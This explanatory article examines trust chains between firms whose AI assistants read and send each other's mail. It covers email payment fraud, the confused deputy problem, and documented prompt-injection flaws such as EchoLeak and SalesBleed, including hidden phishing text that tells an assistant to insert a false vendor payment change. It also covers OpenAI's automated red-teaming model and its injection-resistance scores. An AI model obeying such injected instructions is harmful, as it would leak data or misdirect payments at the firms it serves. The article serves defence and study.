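# Transitive Trust Between Organizations That Both Run AI Assistants

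## Trust between firms whose AI assistants exchange messages

Transitive trust is a computer security term for when A relies on B, B relies on C, and A thereby relies on C without having decided to. Firms have always accepted some of it, since no firm inspects its entire supply chain. An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model connected to a firm's mail, files or other software so that it can read messages and take actions. Assistants create a new form of transitive trust when one firm's assistant acts on messages from another's. A compromise at the sending firm can then change what the receiving firm does, and the receiving firm's own messages can spread the damage to a third firm.

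### A supplier, a buyer and a customer

Take a supplier of machine parts, a buyer that builds the parts into equipment, and a customer that has ordered some of the equipment from the buyer. A routine exchange between them might run like this:

1. The supplier's assistant finds that an invoice does not match the purchase order and emails the buyer to ask about it. Nobody at the supplier reads the email before it goes out.
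2. The buyer's assistant opens the email and searches the buyer's stored messages for anything about the order. Nobody at the buyer reads the incoming text.
3. The buyer's assistant updates the order record, moving the delivery date back a week. Nobody looks at the change until somebody happens to need the record.
4. The buyer's assistant writes to the customer about the delay. Nobody at the buyer reads this message either, and the customer may have an assistant of its own to receive it.

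The search in the second step is called retrieval. The assistant looks through stored messages and adds the most relevant ones to the text the model reads, so an email that arrived months ago can affect how the assistant handles a different matter today.

*Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts and that companies have yet to work out how much authority the software should have. It is harder to say how common this arrangement is. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 18% of businesses with ten or more employees were using large language models in June 2026. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), covers AI agents, which are closer to the assistants discussed here. It found that 40% of respondents from organizations with revenues above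 $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

Neither figure isolates assistants that handle mail or deal with other firms, and neither measures how often both sides of an exchange use one. Squaring the share of firms that use AI would not give the share of trading pairs in which both do, because adoption clusters in certain industries. In the ONS data, 58% of information and communication businesses use some form of AI, compared with 13% of construction businesses, so two software companies that trade with each other are more likely than an average pair to both use it. Adoption also matters to attackers. The security writer Daniel Miessler (2026), in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, supposes that an attacker with a list of targets would wait until enough of them had AI reading their mail.

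### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly produces a likely next token. When the buyer's assistant handles the invoice query, its software combines the buyer's standing instructions, the supplier's email and any retrieved text into a single sequence. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the usual names for the parts. The prompt is the text that the system's designers wrote and trust, and the data is everything from outside, such as retrieved documents and the results of software tools, which they don't trust.

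The division between instructions and data exists in the design, but nothing enforces it inside the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this problem with SQL injection, an older fault in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that it never executes the text. A language model has no such separate channel. Developers can train it to rank instructions above data, or mark the data so that it stands out, and both measures make errors rarer. David C argues that these measures try to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks, and that the problem may never be fully cured.

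The resulting weakness is prompt injection, in which a model treats text as an instruction although the text's author had no right to instruct it. In the direct form, the author types the text to the model. In the indirect form, the text is inside content that the assistant reads, so the author needs no access to the system. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form to the research literature and singled out email clients that can both read and send messages, because such a client can receive an instruction and pass it on.

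OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example close to the buyer's position. A user asks an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight, and one from an attacker leads the agent to find bank statements in the mailbox and send them out. OpenAI advises users to give agents specific tasks, because a broad request makes it easier for an outsider's text to steer the work. A firm that automates its correspondence can only partly follow that advice. The buyer installed its assistant so that nobody would have to write a request for each email, so its standing instructions can't be much more specific than "deal with invoice queries".

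A hop is the passage of an instruction from one assistant to the next. An instruction that goes from the supplier's assistant to the buyer's and then to the customer's has made two hops. A cascade is a chain of compromises in which each affected assistant or firm affects others. Mistakes can spread the same way without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues mention an early incident in which search chatbots cited each other's misinformation.

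### Why trust does not pass along a chain

The customer deals with the buyer and has perhaps never heard of the supplier. In the 1990s, when companies began to share data over networks, computer scientists asked whether trust like the customer's in the buyer extends to the supplier. Christianson and Harbison argued that it does not in *Why isn't trust transitive?* (1997), presented at a 1996 workshop. They objected to any account of trust under which B "can effectively put things into A's set of trust assumptions" without A's consent or even knowledge, and they denied that anyone has to accept one.

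Reliance does pass along a chain. A party relies on something if it needs that thing to complete an activity. In his doctoral thesis, *Trusting in Computer Systems* (1997), Harbison states that if A relies on B for something and B relies on C for it, then A relies on C for it, whether or not A agrees or is aware of C. The customer needs a correct delivery date, and the buyer's assistant worked out the date from the supplier's email, so the customer relies on the supplier. Harbison thought that people who spoke of "transitive trust", including Cheswick and Bellovin in a 1994 book on firewalls, had confused trust with reliance or delegation. The phrase stayed in use, and it usually describes reliance that nobody chose.

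Trust, for these writers, is a substitute for knowledge. A trusts B when A cannot check and accepts the risk. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, sets out the argument in a simple logic. To say that A trusts B about X is to say:

*if A believes that B says X, then A believes X.*

Let A be the customer, B the buyer and C the supplier. Suppose A trusts B about X, B trusts C about X, and A learns that C has said X. A should not conclude X just because it trusts B's judgement and expects that B would believe the same statement. B might not have heard that statement, since C's saying X to A does not establish what C says to B, or what B would take it to mean.

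In Christianson's counterexample to transitive trust, Carol keeps a spare copy of Bob's cryptographic key. An emergency forces her either to publish the key so that Bob can still get it, or to destroy it so that nobody else can. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice believes the number is the key. Alice is mistaken even though she trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Bob has told her nothing false.

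The same problem can arise in commerce without any secrets. Suppose the supplier and the buyer have long used "order complete" to mean complete except for parts on back order. The buyer's assistant copies the phrase into its message to the customer, who then sets aside a week to install equipment that will arrive without its motors. Nobody lied, but the customer's good reasons for trusting the buyer were not reasons to believe that the order was complete.

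Trusting a firm's honesty is also different from trusting its competence. Harbison describes a finance officer whose employer never doubts his honesty, though his figures tend to need correcting after a long lunch. Similarly, when an AI assistant writes a supplier's mail, a buyer can reasonably consider the supplier honest and still think its messages may be wrong.

Not everyone rejects transitivity. The philosopher's post *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* accepts that reliance is transitive as a description of how people behave, and makes the stronger claim that trust, when it works as it should, is mutual and, as the title implies, transitive. This ideal for good relationships gives a customer little help in deciding whether to believe a forwarded sentence. Christianson mentions a more practical exception in a footnote, a later notion called Trust\*, which is transitive because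 the parties underwrite one another. If the buyer promises to make good any loss that a supplier's error causes the customer, the customer can act on the buyer's messages without knowing who the suppliers are or sharing the buyer's confidence in them.

Christianson notes that reliance need not involve trust when the relying party can verify the result. A customer that can look up the shipment with the carrier still relies on the supplier to send the parts, but no longer has to take anyone's word for the date.

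The argument shows that trusting the buyer gives the customer no reason to believe the supplier, but this should not reassure anyone, because software can act without a reason. Herald, Clarke and Christianson, in *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution*, observe that the standard systems for distributing cryptographic keys implicitly assume that trust is transitive. An assistant that acts on any message from a known business partner has the same assumption built in.

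### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a second old problem, which concerns what a program is allowed to do rather than, as with intransitivity, what a firm should believe. The paper tells a short story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write in that directory, found that it did, and let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

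Hardy could not find a faulty line of code to blame. A rule against that one file name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and a rule against the whole directory would have blocked users with legitimate business in it. Hardy thought the trouble was that the compiler had both its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and authorizes the holder to write to it. A user who wants output in a particular place gives the compiler the capability for that place, and the compiler needs no wider permission of its own to write there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*,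 later proved that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of a program's freedom from confused deputy attacks.

The buyer's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The buyer has authorized it to change order records and write to customers. If the supplier emails a request that names a record the supplier has no right to change, and the assistant changes it, then the supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, has used the buyer's authority without a password to the buyer's systems. Harbison warned of a related problem, hidden delegation, in which authority passes to someone without the knowledge of the person it came from. One of his examples of delegated authority is the right to approve invoices up to a fixed amount. If a buyer gives that right to an assistant that follows instructions in its email, anyone who can email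 the assistant can, in effect, approve invoices up to that amount.

An AI assistant is harder to secure than Hardy's compiler. The compiler took the file name in a fixed place, and engineers could redesign what happened there. A language model has no such place, and any sentence in the email might work as a name, a fact or a command. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting what it can do. He repeats a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, after opening the supplier's email, the buyer's assistant could look up the status of the supplier's own invoice, but it could not move a delivery date or write to the customer, which are the tasks the buyer installed it to do.

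### Three questions about a message

Much of the confusion about messages between assistants comes from mistaking one kind of assurance for another. When the invoice query arrives, the buyer has three separate things to establish.

Authenticity means that a message came from its stated sender, which digital signatures help establish. However, an intruder who has taken over a supplier's mailbox, a familiar tactic in payment fraud, can send email that passes the same technical checks as the supplier's own.

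*Who or what wrote the content?* An authentic email may contain the words of an employee or of the supplier's assistant. It may also contain a paragraph that the assistant copied from one of the supplier's own suppliers, so that text from a firm the buyer has never dealt with appears under the supplier's name. Evidence of who wrote the content, or of who sent it, is a provenance signal.

Authority is the right of a sender or message to bring about a particular action. In Christianson's account of jurisdiction, some statements are true because the right party makes them. If the supplier writes that it is withdrawing an invoice, the invoice is withdrawn. If the supplier writes that the goods arrived on Tuesday, that is only a report, and the buyer's warehouse is better placed to know. If the supplier asks the buyer to tell the customer about a delay, that is only a request, and the supplier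 has no standing to decide the matter, even if the email is genuine and no matter who wrote it. Authority therefore has to be settled separately for each action. The same message may be enough to open a query about an invoice but far from enough to change the bank account the buyer pays into.

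## Business email compromise and how firms defended against it

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal impersonates a trusted business contact or takes over their email account, usually to redirect a payment. In the machine-parts example, the buyer might get an email saying that the supplier has changed banks. The fraud is more than a decade old and needs no AI at either firm. Its court cases, loss figures and defences are a guide to what could happen when software reads the email instead of a clerk.

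### From a fake boss to a real supplier's mailbox

In the crudest form of business email compromise, a criminal poses as the company's chief executive and tells someone in the finance department to send money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated nine companies that had fallen for email fraud and published its findings in October 2018. The nine lost nearly $100 million and recovered almost none of it, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Business Insurance's *Nine companies lost $1 million or more apiece to cyber fraud* reports that one of them made 14 payments at the request of a fake executive and lost more than $45 million before a foreign bank uncovered the fraud.

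A scammer who impersonates an executive exploits an employee's deference to the boss, but has to invent a reason for the payment. Impersonating a supplier is easier because the victim really owes the money and only the destination is wrong.

Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, ran the best-known fraud of this kind from about 2013 to 2015. Fortune (2017) identified the victims as Google and Facebook, and their supplier as Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese hardware maker. According to the court record, as summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, he registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the supplier and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Emails that appeared to come from the supplier's staff then directed the two companies to pay those accounts for goods and services they had actually bought from the real supplier.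 They sent more than $120 million, with $99 million from Facebook and $23 million from Google, according to CyberScoop.

The fraud used the trust between a large customer and a regular supplier. The missing check was asking a known contact at Quanta whether the company had new bank accounts. Comparing the name on the invoice with the name on the account would not have helped, since Rimasauskas had made them match. Paperwork did not stop him either, because he had forged invoices, contracts and letters submitted to banks to explain the large transfers. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. Computing's *US court jails scammer who fleeced Facebook and Google out of $120m* reports that Google and Facebook executives said they had recovered most of the money.

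Rimasauskas imitated a supplier's email from outside. Other criminals broke into the supplier's account, and the SEC found such cases among the nine companies it investigated. According to CCH (2018) and JD Supra's *SEC Issues Report on Cyber Fraud Against Public Companies, Internal Control Requirements*, they wrote to purchasing staff, learned about real purchase orders and invoices, asked for a change of bank details, and attached invoices with the new account number. These frauds gave victims fewer reasons for suspicion than the fake executives did. The second company in Business Insurance's account paid eight such invoices, worth $1.5 million, over several months, and discovered the fraud only when the real supplier complained about overdue bills.

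Public records do not always show which relationship a criminal used. On August 14, 2019, a European subsidiary of Toyota Boshoku, a maker of car interior parts, sent about four billion yen ($37 million) to a fraudster. *Toyota Boshoku Corporation lost over $37 Million following BEC attack* (Paganini, 2019) quotes a statement in which the company attributed the loss to "fraudulent payment directions from a malicious third party". The company said it recognized the fraud soon afterwards, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Toyota Subsidiary Suffers $37m BEC Loss* adds that it quickly brought in lawyers and reported the loss to the local authorities. The statement leaves open whether the sender posed as an executive or a supplier, so readers can conclude only that the subsidiary's staff acted on payment instructions without establishing who had given them.

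### Why a hijacked thread passes the checks

A criminal with access to a mailbox can also reply to an existing conversation, a technique known as thread hijacking. Researchers at Cisco Talos describe attackers who took control of an organization's mail server and added malicious replies to threads between its staff and outside partners. These replies came from the same server as the genuine messages earlier in the thread.

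Receiving mail systems use the standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC to test whether a message came from the domain in the sender's address, meaning the part after the @ sign. These checks can detect a sender who types in somebody else's address. They do not detect a lookalike domain, perhaps one letter different from the supplier's, because the criminal owns that domain and can configure it properly. A reply that an intruder sends from the supplier's real account also passes, because it comes from the supplier's domain through an authorized server, which signs it like any other mail.

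A hijacked thread also gets past an attentive clerk's informal checks, because the names and order number are right and the earlier messages appear below in the usual order. The clerk needs to know whether the supplier's finance department decided to change banks, and nothing in the email can confirm that if an attacker controls the mailbox.

### Complaints and losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) ranks BEC second to investment fraud by money lost. The averages below are the report's losses divided by its number of complaints.

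| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Complaints rose 16% in 2025 and losses rose 10%, so the average loss fell slightly. Losses have grown faster over the longer term. Akin Gump's *SEC Warns Companies of Potential Internal Accounting Control Violations* gives an estimate of $675 million for 2017, less than a quarter of the 2025 figure, and about $5 billion for the years since 2013. Perkins Coie, another law firm, cites an FBI figure of more than $12 billion over almost the same period. That figure includes attempted losses and covers victims in 150 countries, so quoting it beside the annual totals would wrongly suggest that losses had fallen.

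These numbers include only reported crimes, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never come forward. A rise in complaints can therefore mean more fraud or more reporting. The FBI also assigns each complaint to a single type of crime and may revise the type or the loss later. Some people file twice, though analysts try to remove duplicate losses. The category also covers more than fraud between firms. People aged 60 or over filed 4,566 of the 2025 complaints, with losses of $568 million, some for a business and others for themselves. In one case the FBI describes, a retirement-age buyer of a property in Missouri received false payment instructions in an email supposedly from the title company.

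In 2025 only 135 BEC complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million, or 1% of all BEC losses. This probably undercounts criminals' use of AI, since the FBI applies the label when a complaint refers to AI, and a victim who received a fluent, machine-written email would have no reason to mention it.

### Emotet, and fraud that spread by reply

In BEC, a criminal usually studies one relationship and writes to one victim. Emotet, a malware family, automated part of that work. It infected a computer, stole messages from the owner's email program, and used them to write to the owner's correspondents. Opening the attachment or link in one of these emails could infect the correspondent's computer and give Emotet more messages to steal.

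*Emotet scales use of stolen email content for context-aware phishing* (2019), by the security firm Kryptos Logic, describes automated replies to stolen email threads, sent to the original participants with the earlier messages still attached. The firm judged, with moderate confidence, that the theft of emails had begun in November 2018, which would mean the operators had collected conversations for about five months before the replies appeared in bulk. The targets it sampled included almost every type of organization. Emotet also sent stolen passwords and message contents to other infected computers, chosen at random, so a firm's confidential mail could end up on computers around the world because one of its correspondents had opened a file.

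Palo Alto Networks' *Case Study* follows the infection of a single Windows computer at 16:31 on September 3, 2020. Within three minutes, Emotet had stolen the latest message from the computer's inbox. Within an hour and 51 minutes, the person who wrote that message had received a fake reply with an infected document attached. The reply carried the name of the infected computer's owner, but its email headers pointed to a machine in Brazil.

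Emotet therefore had a weakness that a true mailbox takeover lacks, because it put one person's name on mail sent from someone else's computer. Kryptos Logic had not seen it pair a stolen password with the matching sender, and as long as that remained true, SPF and DKIM could help. The recipient could also infer from the false reply that at least one participant in the thread was already infected, as Trend Micro's *Further Emotet Evolution* explains. The infected participant was not always the apparent sender. Palo Alto Networks found that in a conversation among several firms, the reply could carry the name of any of them.

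The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected with Emotet between April 2020 and January 2021. An earlier infection cost a North Carolina school district more than $1.4 million and left it without its network for about two weeks. Police in several countries stopped Emotet in January 2021 by taking over servers and using its own update mechanism to cut infected computers off from its operators. It returned that November, but by July 2023 ESET's *What's up with Emotet* (2023) described it as silent and inactive.

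Emotet used stolen correspondence to spread from firm to firm, so the attacker did not have to research the relationships between them. It still needed a person to open a file or follow a link at each new computer. Many people did not, and the delay gave others time to raise the alarm. An assistant that opens every message on arrival would remove that delay, although reading a message would not necessarily compromise the assistant.

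### Call-backs, second approvals, holds and recalls

The most direct defence against a false change of bank details is to telephone the supplier before paying. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises firms never to change a payment without verifying the change with the intended recipient. The caller has to use a number the firm already had on file, because a criminal who writes the email can also put a false phone number in it. This is a form of out-of-band confirmation, which means checking a request through a separate channel that the message did not supply.

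The evidence for the call-back comes more from individual cases than from measurement. In the supplier frauds that the SEC examined, the real suppliers knew nothing of the new accounts and objected once they noticed that they had not been paid. A phone call to them would have exposed the fraud months earlier. The defence is weaker if the criminal has also compromised the second channel. The FBI now includes compromised phone numbers and virtual meetings in its definition of BEC, and warns that criminals can use a cloned voice to request a payment. A cloned voice is much less useful if the clerk hangs up and dials the number on file, unless the criminal also controls that line.

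Dual approval requires a second person to authorize a payment. This makes fraud by an employee harder, but two people who look at the same forged invoice may make the same mistake. The second approver adds protection by checking something else, such as whether anyone made the verification call. The SEC's report describes two companies whose approval rules failed. At one, an accounting employee got around a dual-approval rule by telling unqualified subordinates to sign off on the payments. At the other, an employee misread the rules and approved payments that only the chief financial officer could authorize. The report, as quoted in NYU's *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*, attributes such failures to human weaknesses that made the controls ineffective. The SEC told companies to treat staff training as part of the control.

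A payment hold delays a transfer, such as the first one to a new account, so that someone has time to notice a problem. Its value depends on what happens during the delay. A two-day hold would not have protected the company that paid eight false invoices over several months unless someone had used the two days to call the supplier.

In an Oregon case, a delay and a confirmation worked together. In March 2025 the FBI asked a bank to freeze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from the Missouri property buyer. In April a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank whether the payment instructions were valid. They were not, and the sending bank recalled the money. The city was fortunate that the criminals had used an account with a known victim, because with a new account the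 receiving bank would have had no such reason to ask.

Once a firm has sent the money, recovering it depends mostly on acting quickly. Through a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, FBI staff ask the receiving bank to freeze the funds. In 2025 they used it in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The FBI gives a rate of 61% for transfers within the United States. Its figures imply about 52% for the 326 international cases, where the average transfer was roughly $1 million.

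These results are encouraging but easy to overstate, because they cover several kinds of fraud and only the incidents in which the FBI started the process. They leave out victims who discovered the theft too late for anyone to try to freeze the money. Freezing money also doesn't return it to the victim. Even if every frozen dollar had come from BEC, the total would equal only 22% of the BEC losses reported that year. A recall also has to catch up with rapid transfers, such as those Rimasauskas arranged to move his victims' payments through banks in Latvia, Cyprus, Slovakia, Lithuania, Hungary and Hong Kong.

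### Which firm bears the loss

If nobody recovers the money, the supplier is still unpaid, but the buyer believes it has paid. Both are victims, and US courts have had to decide which should bear the loss. Several have borrowed a principle from the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that governs much of American commerce. Its rules on cheques obtained by impostors shift losses towards a party whose failure to take ordinary care contributed to them.

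In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), a buyer had sent $570,000 for a group of trucks to a fraudster's account. The buyer had received payment instructions that conflicted with earlier ones and had not called the seller to ask which were right. A federal court in Florida left the loss with the buyer because it thought the buyer had been in the better position to prevent the fraud.

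In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a federal appeals court gave more weight to the security of the seller's email. A hacker had broken into the email account of a manager at the selling car dealer and redirected the buying dealer's payment of about $736,000 for 20 Ford Explorers. The trial court ordered the buyer to pay again. The appeals court overturned that judgment and sent the case back for a trial on whether each firm's carelessness had contributed to the loss, in which case the two might have to share it.

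The decisions give the buyer a reason to confirm new instructions and the supplier a reason to protect its mailbox. Firms can also agree in advance who will pay, much as the parties to Christianson's Trust\* underwrite one another. Both cases concerned people who read emails and could have telephoned, so they do not settle what ordinary care requires of a firm whose assistant handled the exchange.

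### When an assistant replaces the clerk

A clerk who has paid the same supplier for years knows things that no written procedure mentions. She may know that the supplier's bookkeeper is on holiday this week, or that he always complains about the weather before asking for money. She might mention an odd request to a colleague over lunch. These informal checks are unreliable, and they failed in many of the cases behind the losses above, but they give a firm some chance of noticing a fraud that its formal controls would miss. An assistant that works only from messages and records does not have casual conversations with colleagues in which an odd request might come up.

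A second approval can also lose its value. If one assistant prepares a payment and another approves it, both may rely on the same email, and if they use the same model, they may well misread it in the same way. This meets a two-approval rule without adding the independent judgement the rule was meant to secure.

Software is well suited to the dull parts of the work. It can compare the bank details on every invoice with those in the supplier file, including the small invoices that a busy clerk would approve without checking. It can also stop any payment to a changed account until a named employee has recorded a call to the number on file. The employees in the SEC's report skipped or misread rules of this sort, and a payment system that enforced them would not have let a subordinate sign in place of an authorized approver. The payment system has to enforce the rules outside the language model,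 because if the model decides whether a call is necessary, the text of the email can influence the decision.

Firms would also need to make sure that a person sees suppliers' questions about missing payments, since these may be the last warning of fraud. In the SEC's supplier cases, the fraud was discovered because a real supplier asked why its invoices were overdue. In the machine-parts example, that question would go to the buyer's assistant for invoice queries, which would look up the order, find that the buyer had paid, and tell the supplier so. If the supplier also had an assistant, the two assistants could exchange several messages about the missing payment before anyone at either firm learned that the money had gone to a fraudster.

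## How an outside message comes to direct an assistant

Suppose an intruder at the supplier adds an instruction to an otherwise genuine emailed invoice query, and the buyer's assistant changes the wrong record as a result. The attack has six steps: arrival of the email, indexing, retrieval, placement in the text the model reads, the model's response, and the action. The buyer has some way to stop the attack at each step, but some steps give a defender much more information to work with than others.

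### From the inbox to the order record

The buyer's mail server receives the complete email, including any text that an email program would not display. The server can reject a bad sender, scan attachments and strip out hidden text before a model reads the message. These measures are unlikely to catch an instruction written in ordinary visible prose and sent from the supplier's real account.

The buyer's software then adds the email to a search index, usually without anyone opening the email. Many indexes store a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each passage, so a later search can find related text that uses different words. An administrator can keep outside mail out of the index, or store the sender's name with each passage to distinguish a supplier's words from the buyer's own in later steps. Deleting a suspicious email from the inbox does not help if a copy stays in the index.

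The email may have no effect until a search retrieves it, perhaps weeks later. The buyer can restrict the search, for example to messages from the firm that the current task concerns, and can log which stored messages each task used. Without that log, someone investigating a wrong delivery date would study the email the assistant was answering, even though the error came from an email that arrived a month earlier.

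Next, the buyer's software assembles the context, the text that the model reads. This is the last step where ordinary software can remove outside text or label it as data. After that, the outcome depends on the model, which may follow instructions in the outside text despite the label.

The model responds with text, such as a reply or a summary, or with a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something. The buyer's software can inspect a tool call before it runs, but a call to move a delivery date looks the same whether a hostile sentence or a real delay prompted it.

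Finally, the software around the model carries out the call. The call specifies which record will change or which address will receive an email, so nobody has to interpret the supplier's prose. The software can apply a fixed rule to refuse the call or hold it for an employee to approve. This check doesn't cover summaries, because no software acts on them. An employee who reads a false instruction in a summary may carry it out.

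### EchoLeak and SalesBleed

Researchers have demonstrated the whole path in commercial products. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which the security research group Aim Labs disclosed in 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), Copilot processed an email containing hidden text while working in the background and sent out confidential data. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that EchoLeak was the first "zero-click" case, meaning that the victim did not have to open or approve anything.

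ForcedLeak, a later flaw that Ravia described as a variant of EchoLeak, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents that work with a company's customer records. The fix was to enforce Trusted URLs, a control that restricts which outside addresses an agent's output can reach. Salesforce presented the control as protection for when an injection has already succeeded.

A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs got past that control using a set of flaws called SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes how they began with a public web form for sales enquiries. Whatever a stranger typed into the form went into a customer record. When an agent later worked on that record, it followed the stranger's instructions, looked up company names and deal sizes, and sent them out by a route that the link control did not block.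 The attacker never logged in to the victim's system. Zenity noted that the attacker could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach.

三村 (2026) adds in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that an attacker could have made Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat program. Employees would probably trust such a message more than an email from a stranger because their own company's agent had posted it.

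Zenity reported the flaws to Salesforce in June 2026, Salesforce finished closing the gap in its link control on August 18, and Zenity published its findings on September 24. The fix blocks only the last step, where the data got out, so an agent might still mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. Zenity warns that the same danger exists for any agent that reads records from outsiders, displays links or images, and can reach sensitive data. The buyer's assistant would not need to display a link, because the buyer has already authorized it to send email.

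### Hidden instructions in phishing emails

EchoLeak and SalesBleed were researchers' demonstrations, but criminals have begun to try the technique too. On October 7, 2026, the email security firm Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted both recipients and their AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the sample email resembled internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open and hidden text that could lead an assistant to describe the email as legitimate or urgent, in case the recipient had overlooked the email.

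Another of Barracuda's examples is business email compromise carried out through an assistant. An invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add to its summary a false priority item changing a vendor's payment details. An employee who would have questioned the change in a supplier's email might accept it from the company's own assistant, because the summary does not show who made the request.

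This is evidence of attempts but does not establish how often they work. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing tools for attacking agents this way. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before a model reads the email and requiring human approval for payments and vendor changes. Approval adds little protection if the approver reads only the summary, so the call to a number on file remains useful.

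### Training a model to resist

Developers also try to make the model itself harder to deceive. One approach is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in the context. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version whose levels include the system, the developer, the user and tool responses. Developers train the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. A supplier's email reaches the buyer's assistant as a tool response, so it should rank below everything the buyer has said.

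The ranking settles clear conflicts, such as an emailed instruction to ignore the buyer's rules. It helps less with requests that fit the assistant's job. The buyer wants its assistant to act on suppliers' reasonable requests, and an emailed request to correct a delivery date may not conflict with any of the assistant's instructions.

To give its models practice, OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. Finding weaknesses by attacking one's own system is called red-teaming. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other:

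1. The training software picks a task, a defending model, a harmful goal and one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the draft.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering something an outsider could not reach.
4. The defender carries on with its task with the final attack in place.
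5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Both models then update.

The defender has to finish the task because otherwise it could score well by refusing to do anything. The researchers also used many different defenders. In early runs with only one, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the finished attacker found a successful attack against an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The attacker also targeted a working AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. A strong attacker is useful because the defender would learn little from a weak one.

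OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. For one evaluation, the researchers trained the model on the weaker half of a group of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole datasets and all software tasks. Across these tests, the model's resistance rose above 50% and reached 89% at best, although some errors in labelling and scoring made a perfect result impossible. The model resisted every attack that people had written for an earlier public competition. Wallace and colleagues nonetheless conclude that robustness "remains far from solved".

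### What a score of 97.13% measures

OpenAI's current models score higher on indirect prompt injection. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% for Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An appendix from September 22 charts the result for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra. Cross puts that result at 97.13%, citing an analysis of the card by the research blog CellCog.

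The same analysis gives the smallest model, GPT-6 Luna, a score of 95.80%, which implies a failure rate of 4.20%. This is odd because TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of 2.94% for Luna's predecessor, and OpenAI says both new models improved substantially. Either the test changed or one of the figures is wrong, so the decimals deserve little weight.

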